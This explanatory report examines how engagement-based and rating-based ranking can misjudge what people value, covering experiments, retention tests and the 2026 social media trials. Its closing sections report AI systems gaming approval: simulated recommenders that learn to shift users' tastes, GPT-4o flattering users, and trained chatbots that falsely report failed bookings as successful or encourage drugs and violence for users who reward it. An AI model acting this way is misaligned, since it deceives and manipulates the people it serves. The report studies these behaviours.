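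The model also assumes that users know what a visit will be worth on average. If someone thinks p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9, they expect a utility of 1, get −4, and may come back the next day expecting 1 again. Maximising engagement can then push utility below zero. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) found evidence from a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems.

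People are somewhat aware of this, though. When the researchers offered some participants a tool for limiting their own use of social media and other apps, 89% used it. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and on average participants would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. *Digital addiction* (2026), by the same three economists, estimates that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use. That is close to the p = 0.8 row of the first table, where 4 of the 14 items are unwanted. The estimated use due to self-control problems is under 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and over 100 minutes for 13%.

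The same brief gives a reason to doubt that platforms have pushed the typical user's utility to zero. It estimates that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, but cites estimates that a single platform gives them between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. People can be much better off with a platform even if they use it more than they would like.

The model also omits habit, even though participants whom the researchers had paid to cut down on social media were still using it less six weeks after the payments stopped. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that short-video use follows patterns similar to substance abuse. If watching today makes it harder to stay away tomorrow, users may not quit even when their visits have become worthless to them, and the platform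 would lose the one clear warning that the model provides.

Finally, the model holds the content fixed while the user watches, whereas a real recommender system learns from each response. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting break reminders to measure how moreish a feed is: if many people leave at the reminder, the impulsive self was probably keeping them there. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that tried something similar. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and overall use remained higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues suggest that some users liked celebrity videos more than the system had predicted, and that it learned from their responses to show them more. The extra viewing could have come from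 either self, so it is unclear whether those users were better off.

Users can try to teach the system deliberately. In Shirali's *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a user's reflective self refuses tempting items so that the algorithm stops offering them. If a tempting item holds someone for 20 minutes and a more rewarding one for 5, recommending the rewarding one produces more engagement only if they accept the tempting one less than a quarter of the time. Refusing means giving up some enjoyment now for a better feed later, so it is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Shirali finds that a button that requires a little effort, such as an extra click, makes teaching the system much easier.

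### Do creators know what the platform rewards?

Creators in the game know the ranking rule and respond to it perfectly, but real platforms often change their rules without notice. Tubefilter's *The YouTube Shorts algorithm appears to have changed to prioritize newer uploads* describes an apparent change to YouTube's short-video feed that creators had to work out themselves. It also reports that the earlier switch to watch time seemed to favour media companies with the resources to post long videos every day. The game cannot represent that advantage, because its creators all face the same costs and make one item each.

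Many people who post may not respond to engagement at all. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* reports a Twitter experiment in which some users' posts were shown to more people, which on average brought them more engagement. Most of these users did not significantly change their behaviour, but some posted much more. The game is therefore a poor description of the average user. It may still describe much of what people see, because the few who respond strongly also produce more of the content, and professional publishers have more reason than most to study the ranking.

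Creators can also respond to a recommendation algorithm by producing less. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models creators who choose how often to post, and finds that an algorithm that considers only user satisfaction can discourage them from posting. Users get the best of what is available today but have less to choose from later. The paper proposes adjusting how much the algorithm explores to balance users' short-term satisfaction against creators' willingness to keep producing.

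## Does judging a ranking by months of use remove the exploits?

An exploit that disappoints people should eventually lower retention, because disappointed people come back less often. The misleading thumbnail on video A gets clicks even if viewers regret them afterwards. But if videos like A waste enough of people's time, some viewers will open YouTube less, and the number of daily users will fall. A platform that judged its rankings by daily users over many months could then find and drop the exploit without defining clickbait or surveying viewers.

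The difficulty is how long this takes. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. They report that on social media a ranking change can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users. Suppose a platform drops its penalty on clickbait, which at once raises viewing per user by 2% and eventually costs the platform 4% of its daily users. If half of the remaining loss arrives each month, then after t months

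loss of daily users = 4% × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ)

| Time since the change | Viewing per user | Daily users | Total viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | +2% | 0 | +2.0% |
| Two weeks | +2% | −1.1% | +0.9% |
| One month | +2% | −2.0% | 0 |
| Three months | +2% | −3.5% | −1.6% |
| Eventually | +2% | −4.0% | −2.1% |

A two-week launch test on total viewing would approve this change, and a three-month test would reject it.

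### Penalties that paid off late

YouTube saw this pattern in reverse when it demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, which it had noticed on people's home pages in 2015. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Doerr's book, report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group after three months. YouTube reports only the gain in its own account of the test, an increase of 0.5% "over the course of 2.5 months" compared with no demotion.

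The accounts are compatible if watch time was 0.5% higher at the end of the 2.5 months. If YouTube meant the average over the whole period, and the first three weeks averaged a loss of 0.5%, watch time would have had to average almost 0.9% above the holdout over the remaining eight weeks. YouTube's version also makes the decision look easier than it was. People were watching about 500 million hours a day in mid-2015, so a 0.5% loss across the site would have been 2.5 million hours a day, when the company was trying to reach a billion hours a day.

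Facebook tested the opposite change by removing some penalties for low quality from the ranking formula for a random group of users. Removing the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements, made the biggest difference. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

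This is the best evidence that people eventually tire of clickbait, but the two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the drop. Facebook also removed several penalties together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of clickbait. The test probably understates the harm of dropping the penalties for everyone, because publishers still had to avoid them to reach the rest of Facebook's users.

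In a similar case, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's results less relevant for some users, who then typed more queries to complete the same task but gradually came back less often. A team that counted queries would have called the worse results an improvement. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports much the same pattern in an experiment with search advertisements. Users shown the most ads made 5.31 searches each, compared with 5.14 in the control group, but their daily engagement was about 2% lower and the gap widened during the test.

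Facebook waited longest to see a gain from sending fewer notifications. Usage fell at first, but the company's data scientists say in *Analytics at Meta* (2023) that they kept the experiment going for a year on a hunch that happier users would come back by themselves. By the end, people who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the control group.

### Ads that people learn to ignore

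These tests show that behaviour changed, but in a long test it is hard to separate changes in the users from other changes. Google's search advertising team worked out a way to do this in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015). They wanted to know whether bad ads teach people to stop looking at ads, which they call ads blindness, and whether good ads teach people to look more.

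Suppose Google shows one group of users its normal page and another group a page with more ads. After three months, the groups click on ads at different rates. Part of the difference comes from the extra ads on the page today, and part comes from what users have learned over three months of seeing them. The immediate effect is usually much larger and shifts with the season and with other changes to the system, so even a small error in estimating it can hide the effect of learning.

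Google solved this by showing both groups page A at the end of the test. Since everyone then saw the same page, any remaining difference in clicks must have come from what people saw before. This method gives no results until the test is over, so Google added another group. Each day it picked a new random set of users who normally saw page A and showed them page B for that day only. It then compared them with the people who had been seeing B all along. If 5.0% of the newcomers clicked on an ad and only 4.6% of the long-term group did, B had made people about 8% less willing to click.

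Hohnhold and colleagues applied this method to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. Each time, people's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, following a curve of the same shape as the one in the table above. The quality of the ads determined the final level. Google had used such studies in 2011 to give more weight in its ad auctions to how satisfied people were after clicking. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and says this was good for users and business.

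Google's study followed browsers rather than people, so someone who cleared their cookies dropped out of the long-term group. Each data point took about three months to collect, so the team had very few. It also found changes to the page's design much harder to predict than changes to the ads. *Evaluating for the Long Term* cites a test at the music service Pandora in which the effects of extra ads after a year could be more than double those at two months, so three months may not be enough. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a simpler method from Microsoft that doesn't need Google's extra group, but seasonal changes can distort its results more easily.

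How much people mind ads also varies. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* found that people who had seen intrusive ads on Yahoo's front page visited, searched and clicked up to 6% less, and that the effect lasted more than sixty days. But when Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that hid 82% of the Facebook ads shown to 1,810 volunteers, time on the site rose by only 6%. Most of the volunteers had evidently been putting up with the ads. A company that tracked only whether people left would conclude that the ads did users very little harm, and it could be wrong.

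### How often does a longer test change the answer?

Judging a ranking by months of use usually doesn't remove the exploits. Netflix reviewed 200 experiments and found that in 95% of them, it would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft reported that it found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Most participants at the 2026 workshop agreed that reversals are rare, and that published examples make them look more common because reversals are more interesting to write about.

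But the workshop's exceptions were changes to content quality and relevance, games that push players to spend, and some pricing tests. A short test may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of a clickbait penalty, even if it is a good guide for most other changes a platform makes.

Platforms with more than ten million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year. If Netflix's 5% rate of disagreement held elsewhere, each platform would make 500 or more decisions a year that another six weeks of data would have changed. The true rate may be higher, because teams tend to stop tests that look bad, and nobody can count the reversals that would have followed. A change like YouTube's tabloid demotion, which began with a loss, might never reach its third month.

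As a test runs longer, the size of an effect changes more often than its direction. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In the three-month test of 2020, it fell by an average of 20%. When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, the resulting increase in daily viewers kept growing for more than four months.

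### Predicting six months from one week

No platform can run thousands of six-month tests, so companies try to predict the long-run effect of a change from its first week or two. A **surrogate** is a short-run measure, or a combination of them, used in place of the long-run one. The simplest is the early version of the same measure. For example, if every 1% rise in first-week visits in past tests led to a 0.6% rise in visits six months later, a change that raises first-week visits by 0.5% should raise visits at six months by 0.3%. Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate surrogates often do no better than this simple one.

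A combined surrogate adds several early effects together:

predicted long-run effect = b₁ × (early effect on clicks) + b₂ × (early effect on comments) + …

The weights b are hard to estimate. One way is to compare what users did in their first week with whether they are still active six months later. But people with a lot of free time both comment more now and visit more six months later, so comments would get a large weight even if commenting brought no one back. When researchers checked several methods of this kind against Pandora's 21-month experiment, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Two companies at the workshop nevertheless found that such surrogates led to much the same launch decisions as the long-run results.

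Learning the weights from past experiments is safer, but chance differences between the test and control groups can also produce misleading weights. Suppose a change does nothing, but the test group happens to contain a few more keen users than the control group. The test group's first-week clicks and six-month visits will both be higher. Across many such tests, the two measures will rise and fall together, and it will look as if clicks cause people to stay. One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly into halves and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. A chance surplus of keen users in one half then doesn't affect the measurement in the other. But a platform needs at least as many long experiments as there are weights to learn, and most platforms have too few.

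Surrogates also reintroduce the problem of Goodhart's law. One workshop participant described a team that finds that engagement at seven days correlates with engagement at 60 days, and then starts sending people a notification every seven days. Seven-day engagement rises, but it no longer predicts long-term engagement. Even if the company's real goal is still years of use, it ships the change that does best in the first week, so an exploit only has to raise engagement in that week.

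A short test also includes few of the people who rarely visit and none of those who stay away for the whole test, perhaps because the feed has become too hard to stop using.

### Can return visits reveal what a session was worth?

The timing of people's visits may contain more information than their number. This is the idea behind the model by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in which the pull of a useful session outlasts that of a moreish one. In simplified form, and with invented rates of decay, a session adds this much to someone's rate of return t days later:

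added return rate = u × e^(−t/10) + m × e^(−t)

Here u is how useful the session was and m is how moreish it was. A day later, a useful session (u = 0.30, m = 0) and a moreish one (u = 0, m = 0.74) each add about 0.27 visits a day. After five days, the useful session still adds 0.18 visits a day, while the moreish one adds 0.005. A platform that ranked by next-day return could not tell these sessions apart, but one that looked at the whole pattern of visits could estimate u and rank by that.

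This makes next-day return, which Bakhshi and colleagues used to choose between Meta's survey questions, look like a doubtful test. But the method works only if temptation wears off quickly, and the habit effects that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured lasted for weeks. If a tempting feed builds a habit that lasts as long as the memory of a useful session, the two curves have the same shape, and the model will count the habit as value.

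### Use that people regret and repeat

Retention falls when content makes people leave, but not when they regret the content and still come back. Suppose someone opens a video app every evening, means to watch for 20 minutes and watches for 60. They count as one daily user, and still would if a better ranking let them stop after 20 minutes, but the platform would lose two thirds of their viewing and the advertising that goes with it. Counting sessions is no better, because someone who checks the app ten times a day counts ten times as much as someone who finds what they wanted at the first attempt.

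Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attribute 31% of use to self-control problems, so regretted use is substantial, and all of it comes from people who have not left. In the two-selves model, people quit only once their visits are worth nothing to them. Even in that model, judging a ranking by retention protects people only from a feed that is worse than no feed.

A platform can also raise retention without improving anything it shows. Pinterest spent more than a year testing a badge, a small marker that signals something new. Daily users rose by 7% soon after it was introduced and were still up by 2.5% later. Some of those people may have been glad of the reminder, but the figures would be the same if the badge had merely made them check, so a company judging by retention would keep it either way. Facebook's notifications show that such prompts can also backfire, so a long test does detect the ones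 that annoy people enough.

### Which survey models does Meta keep?

Platforms often use retention to decide how to use survey answers, even though surveys were supposed to fill this gap. In its 2026 account of the Reels survey model, Meta says that it deployed the model in its ranking system in several ways and that each improved "tier 0" retention metrics, presumably the ones it cares about most. It argues that matching people's true interests makes them return to the app more often.

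That may well be true, and if it is, users and the company both gain. But Meta doesn't say how many other uses of the survey it tried. If it keeps a use only when retention rises, every use it keeps will have raised retention, whether or not surveys and retention generally agree. The interesting cases are those in which people say they prefer a feed that they would visit less. Facebook had such a case in 2020, when it demoted posts that users would call bad for the world. It chose the weaker of two demotions because the stronger one reduced visits.

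George Volichenko worked on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, when it proposed turning on a reminder to take a break by default for younger teenagers. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Volichenko's testimony that managers refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics measure how long and how often people use Meta's products. Volichenko left because of a difference in values, so this is one side's account. Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, objected to the focus on a single feature, and Meta has turned the reminder on by default for teenagers since it launched separate teen accounts in 2024.

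### What executives said in court

The trials of 2026 depended on whether returning to an app and spending time on it shows that people value it. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman whom the court called Kaley sued Meta and YouTube, claiming they had designed their products to addict her as a child.

Goodrow, by now a vice president at YouTube, told the jury in February that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," according to Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026). He said it was designed to give people the most value, and that endless scrolling would mean its recommendations had failed. Mark Lanier, Kaley's lawyer, replied by pointing to the billion-hour goal, autoplay, and the fact that Goodrow's pay rose with the share price.

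Goodrow's statement is hard to reconcile with the years before 2017, when watch time was the company's target and the basis of its ranking. It is more plausible for the system since then, which uses surveys and demotions that reduce watch time at least in the short run. YouTube now tells creators that the goal of its algorithm is to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". But YouTube has to infer long-term satisfaction, and if it does so partly from return visits, Lanier's objection applies to the new goal as well.

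A few days earlier, Zuckerberg had testified that Meta once set its teams goals for time spent, but that he had decided to focus on "utility and value instead". *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (Lee, 2026) reports that he dated the change to 2017 in a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico. Lanier showed the Los Angeles jury internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per person in 2023 to 46 in 2026.

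Zuckerberg denied that the milestones reflected an effort to maximise scrolling, and called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. A company can forecast that people will spend 15% more time on a better product without making that a target. But the milestones came from material about goals, and if managers judged teams by them, calling them forecasts would make little difference. It isn't clear from the public reports whether they were forecasts or targets.

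Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports an exchange about the proxy itself. Zuckerberg described his "basic assumption" that "if something is valuable, then people will do it more". Lanier asked whether people might also do something more because they were addicted to it. Zuckerberg conceded that this can happen, but said he did not believe this was true of Meta's apps.

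His assumption is partly reasonable. People generally spend more time on things they value, and few would keep opening an app for years if they got nothing from it. But more time doesn't necessarily mean more value. If the 31% estimate held for Instagram, about 12 of the 40 minutes would come from self-control problems, and you couldn't tell from the figures whether the extra six minutes were more like those 12 or the other 28.

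### How the trials ended

In March the Los Angeles jury found that negligence by both companies had been a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial in June and that both companies filed notices of appeal in July. The companies had argued that Kaley's difficulties came mainly from her home life, and that no scientific link exists between the design of their apps and her condition. YouTube also maintains that it is a video service, not social media. The verdict concerns one heavy user, so it doesn't show how common such harm is.

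A larger case against Meta, brought by American states, went to trial in Oakland on 18 August. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes the documents the states produced. A 2016 email gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". An internal study of long-term retention looked at children aged about 10 to 12 and, in the words of the states' lawyer, found that "the younger a kid is when they start using the app, the better".

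If the lawyer's summary is fair, that study illustrates what retention leaves out. Children who start young may stay because they like the app or because they formed the habit early, and the retention figure is the same in either case. Meta's lawyer accepted that some users struggle but said research shows no clear link between using the apps and poorer well-being in adolescents. Both sides quoted the same internal survey, in which one in five teenagers felt worse after using Meta's apps and 41% felt positive.

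The court never ruled on who was right, because Meta settled with the states on 26 August, before Zuckerberg could testify. The judge approved the agreement that day. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) puts the cost at between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion, most of it spread over ten years, and notes that Meta admits no liability. Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day across its apps and lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees otherwise. It must also interrupt them after 60 and 90 minutes and offer a chronological feed of accounts they follow.

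The agreement limits time directly instead of trusting Meta to find a better measure of value, and its drafters expected people to look for ways around it. Videos of 22 minutes or more don't count towards the two-hour daily limit, but the exemption excludes compilations of shorter clips and videos padded with silence or a still image. That limit falls to one hour per app if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent rules. Meta has urged TikTok and YouTube to do so, and its chief legal officer said the framework "will only work if all our peers join us". Meta has an obvious interest in saying this, since teenagers who reach the limit on Instagram can keep watching elsewhere.

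## What gets past satisfaction ratings and long horizons?

If engagement ranking shows people posts they would rather not see, ranking by what they say they want should produce a noticeably different feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. For each post, shown in random order, participants reported how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

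The table shows the differences between the engagement-ranked posts and the newest ones, in standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of +0.47 would mean the average engagement-ranked post seemed angrier than about 68% of the newest posts. A difference of +0.06 would put it above only about 52%.

| What participants reported | Engagement-ranked posts compared with newest posts |
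|---|---|
| Author's anger, all posts | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political posts | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger, all posts | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness, all posts | +0.12 |
| Author's hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

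People slightly preferred the engagement-ranked posts overall, but among political posts they preferred the newest ones. The extra time people spend on Twitter with engagement ranking is therefore poor evidence that they want the political posts it selects. Milli and colleagues got similar results when the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the posts' emotions and politics.

### Ranking by what people said they wanted

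Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same pool of about twenty posts. A post scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring posts made up the feed.

This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked one, and it made people happier. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. For example, if an engagement-ranked feed contains two attacks on each side and the reader objects only to those on their own, ranking by the reader's answers halves the number of attacks but leaves every attack on the other side in place. The feed also did no better than engagement ranking at improving how readers felt about the other side.

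Posts could get only three possible scores, so many tied, and Milli and colleagues had been choosing among them at random. When they instead broke ties in favor of less hostile posts, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. Evidently, some of the available posts attacked nobody and people liked them just as well.

The main reason for caution is that the pool had twenty posts, about half of them chosen by engagement ranking. It may have held few civil posts from the other side, and people may have rejected the other side's posts because those in the pool were unpleasant. A platform choosing from thousands of candidates might find some that people would welcome. The comparison with the newest posts may also understate the effect of engagement ranking, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them.

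### Race and religion on Facebook

On Facebook, stated preferences look like a remedy for favouritism towards one's own group. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, started from the idea that people show more prejudice when they choose quickly. In their model, the log-odds that someone engages with a post are

u × (1 − b)

where u is what the post is worth to that person and b is a bias against authors from another group. For authors from the person's own group, b is zero. For others, it is larger when people choose quickly.

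Suppose every post has u = 1 and b is 0.2. People then engage with 73% of posts from their own group and 69% of posts from the other. The gap is small, but a system that ranks by expected engagement would show them every post from their own group before any from the other, even though all the posts are worth the same.

Agan and colleagues first tested the idea in a laboratory, where participants chose films that strangers had recommended. Participants favoured strangers whose names suggested their own group, especially when rushed. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried choices.

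Agan and colleagues then asked 662 American Facebook users to share their screens in video interviews. Interviewers recorded the apparent race of the people behind the first 60 posts in each feed, while the users rated how much they wanted to see each person's post. Among posts with equal ratings, Facebook ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. In India, the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users and found a gap of 1.11 places. The users' ratings showed little or no preference for either group.

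Facebook's friend suggestions showed no detectable bias of this kind, and people reported thinking more carefully about whom to befriend than about which posts to respond to. The two systems differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the theory than the laboratory experiment. People may also have hidden a racial preference from an interviewer who could see their screen, though they did not know the study was about race, and none of the 50 people asked to guess its purpose mentioned race.

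Ranking by ratings would have reduced favouritism by race and religion on Facebook, whereas on Twitter it increased the share of posts from people's own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate. This is plausible, since many people would defend their dislike of the other party but few would defend ranking a friend's post lower because of the friend's race. If so, surveys can correct only the biases that people would disown.

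### What do ratings leave out?

A rating can't reveal a falsehood that the viewer believes, so YouTube doesn't rely on surveys to keep flat-Earth videos out of its recommendations. A 2026 experiment led by Jason Burton found the same problem with ordinary political argument. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, first voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people stated their beliefs about those topics before and after reading feeds of three posts.

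One group saw posts that their own political side had approved of, to imitate personalised engagement ranking. They ended up with less accurate and more polarised beliefs than people who saw any other feed, including one with randomly chosen posts. Yet they rated what they had read as more "insightful". A platform that used those ratings to choose between the feeds would have picked the one that misled people most. Choosing posts for their expected effect on accuracy made people's factual judgements more accurate, but this method requires questions whose answers can be checked.

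Ratings also leave out harm to people who are not surveyed. If a platform shows an attack on a politician's supporters only to the politician's opponents, the attack can please everyone who sees it. The supporters never rate it, though they may suffer if it makes others more hostile to them.

Gradual changes in taste are even harder to detect, because people rate each post by their tastes at the time. Someone who watches angrier and angrier political videos for a year may say they are satisfied in every survey, and by the end honestly give five stars to a video they would have turned off at the start.

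### How could changing people's tastes pay off?

Ranking by long-run use gives a recommender system an incentive to change people's tastes. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a system that plans ahead can increase long-run use by moving people towards the easier ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this "user tampering". They define a system as exploiting user tampering if it learns to make recommendations that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's tastes.

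They simulated a system that recommends 30 political articles to each user, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. They assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

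If each right-wing article raised that user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by five percentage points, seven would raise it from 40% to 75%.

| Strategy | Expected clicks, first 7 articles | Expected clicks, next 23 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing articles throughout | 2.8 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| Seven right-wing articles, then left-wing ones | 0.7 | 17.25 | 17.95 |

A system gets almost 50% more clicks if it provokes the user first. A system that considered only the next click would never do this, because it would be giving up a 40% chance of a click for a 10% chance. With these numbers, a system would have to plan at least eight articles ahead to gain anything from the strategy.

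Rewarding the system for high ratings instead of clicks would not remove the incentive. If we treat the percentages as the chance of a five-star rating, the sums are the same, and the user ends the session more satisfied than they otherwise would.

In the simulation, the system learned this strategy without anyone programming it in. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the opposing side, and the rest showing articles the user now agreed with more strongly. It did the same to partisan users who were not in its training. It did not do this to centrists, because the simulation gave it no way to polarise them.

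But a much simpler system performed about as well by recommending articles at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this concerning because the learning system kept settling on the manipulative strategy when a mostly harmless alternative was nearly as good. It also means that a company could avoid the manipulative strategy with little loss in performance, at least in a setting this simple.

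### Judging a feed by someone's earlier tastes

One remedy is to judge recommendations partly by the tastes people had before the system influenced them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users. They describe a person's tastes and an item's features as lists of numbers, u and x, and calculate the item's value as

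value = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

The same item can then receive several scores. For example, a quarrelsome political video scores high by the current tastes of someone who has come to enjoy quarrels, but low by the tastes that person had a year earlier. Carroll and colleagues also scored items by the tastes people would have developed under random recommendations, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender system.

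They compared a system that maximised immediate engagement with two that planned ahead. One of the planners maximised engagement alone, and the other weighted all three scores equally.

| System | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead for engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
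| Planning ahead for all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The engagement planner scored best on current tastes and worst on the other two scores. It had moved people towards tastes that made their choices more predictable and so easier to serve. The short-sighted system moved people in the same direction, though less, so a short horizon is only a partial safeguard. Planning for all three scores largely solved the problem but produced 30% less engagement than the engagement planner.

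This remedy also has a drawback for users, because people sometimes want their tastes to change. If recommendations lead someone who dislikes jazz to love it, judging the system by their original tastes still penalises it for every jazz record. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed, and they treat unfamiliar changes as a reason for further investigation. A platform would also have to infer tastes from behaviour, whereas the researchers knew them exactly in the simulation.

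### Has a real platform done this?

Both teams built a reward for changing people's tastes into their simulations, so their results show that a system can learn to exploit such a reward, but not that platforms offer one. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Google and Facebook do use reinforcement learning in recommendation, but showing that a real system tampers with its users would require evidence that it chose items because of their later effect on taste. None of the experiments described here provides that evidence.

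Field experiments have tested the weaker claim that a feed's content can change people's attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed what 1,256 American users saw on X for seven days in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for political violence, and flagged those with at least four. A browser extension then moved flagged posts lower in some users' feeds and added more of them to others'.

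People who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects are statistically significant but uncertain, and the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Seeing fewer flagged posts also made people less angry and sad while using X, but those differences had disappeared by the final survey.

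Experiments that changed a whole ranking have mostly found smaller effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which researchers working with Meta gave people chronological feeds, removed reshared posts, or showed them less content from sources that shared their politics. None of these changes affected polarisation. A 2026 study in *Nature* that switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds found mixed effects on political opinions and no effect on hostility between parties.

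These results are evidence against the idea that engagement ranking quickly reshapes people's politics. They are weaker evidence about tastes in general, since someone can come to prefer angrier videos without feeling any differently about a party. People who switched to a chronological feed had also already spent years with the algorithm, so any earlier change in their tastes might have lasted throughout the experiment.

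### Chatbots that learned to flatter

Chatbots are a more direct test of what happens when ratings become the target, because companies have trained them on users' approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

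OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe, and the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

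OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a similar reason. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users had responded well. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

This is good evidence that approval can mislead both as a training target and as a launch test. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the thumbs-up data did on its own, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The flattery was also obvious enough that the company acted within days.

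In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should reduce flattery that people tire of. But if people come to depend on being agreed with, a longer horizon would reward the chatbot for encouraging that dependence.

### Manipulating only the people who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) isolated the effect of approval by training small language models on ratings alone. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or down. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the researchers continued until ratings stopped rising.

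The chatbots began with ordinary safety training but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, one learned to tell users their booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. Another learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. In therapy-like conversations, a chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted permission to take drugs or be violent.

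Williams and colleagues accepted that most real people would not reward such encouragement, so they repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from details of their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

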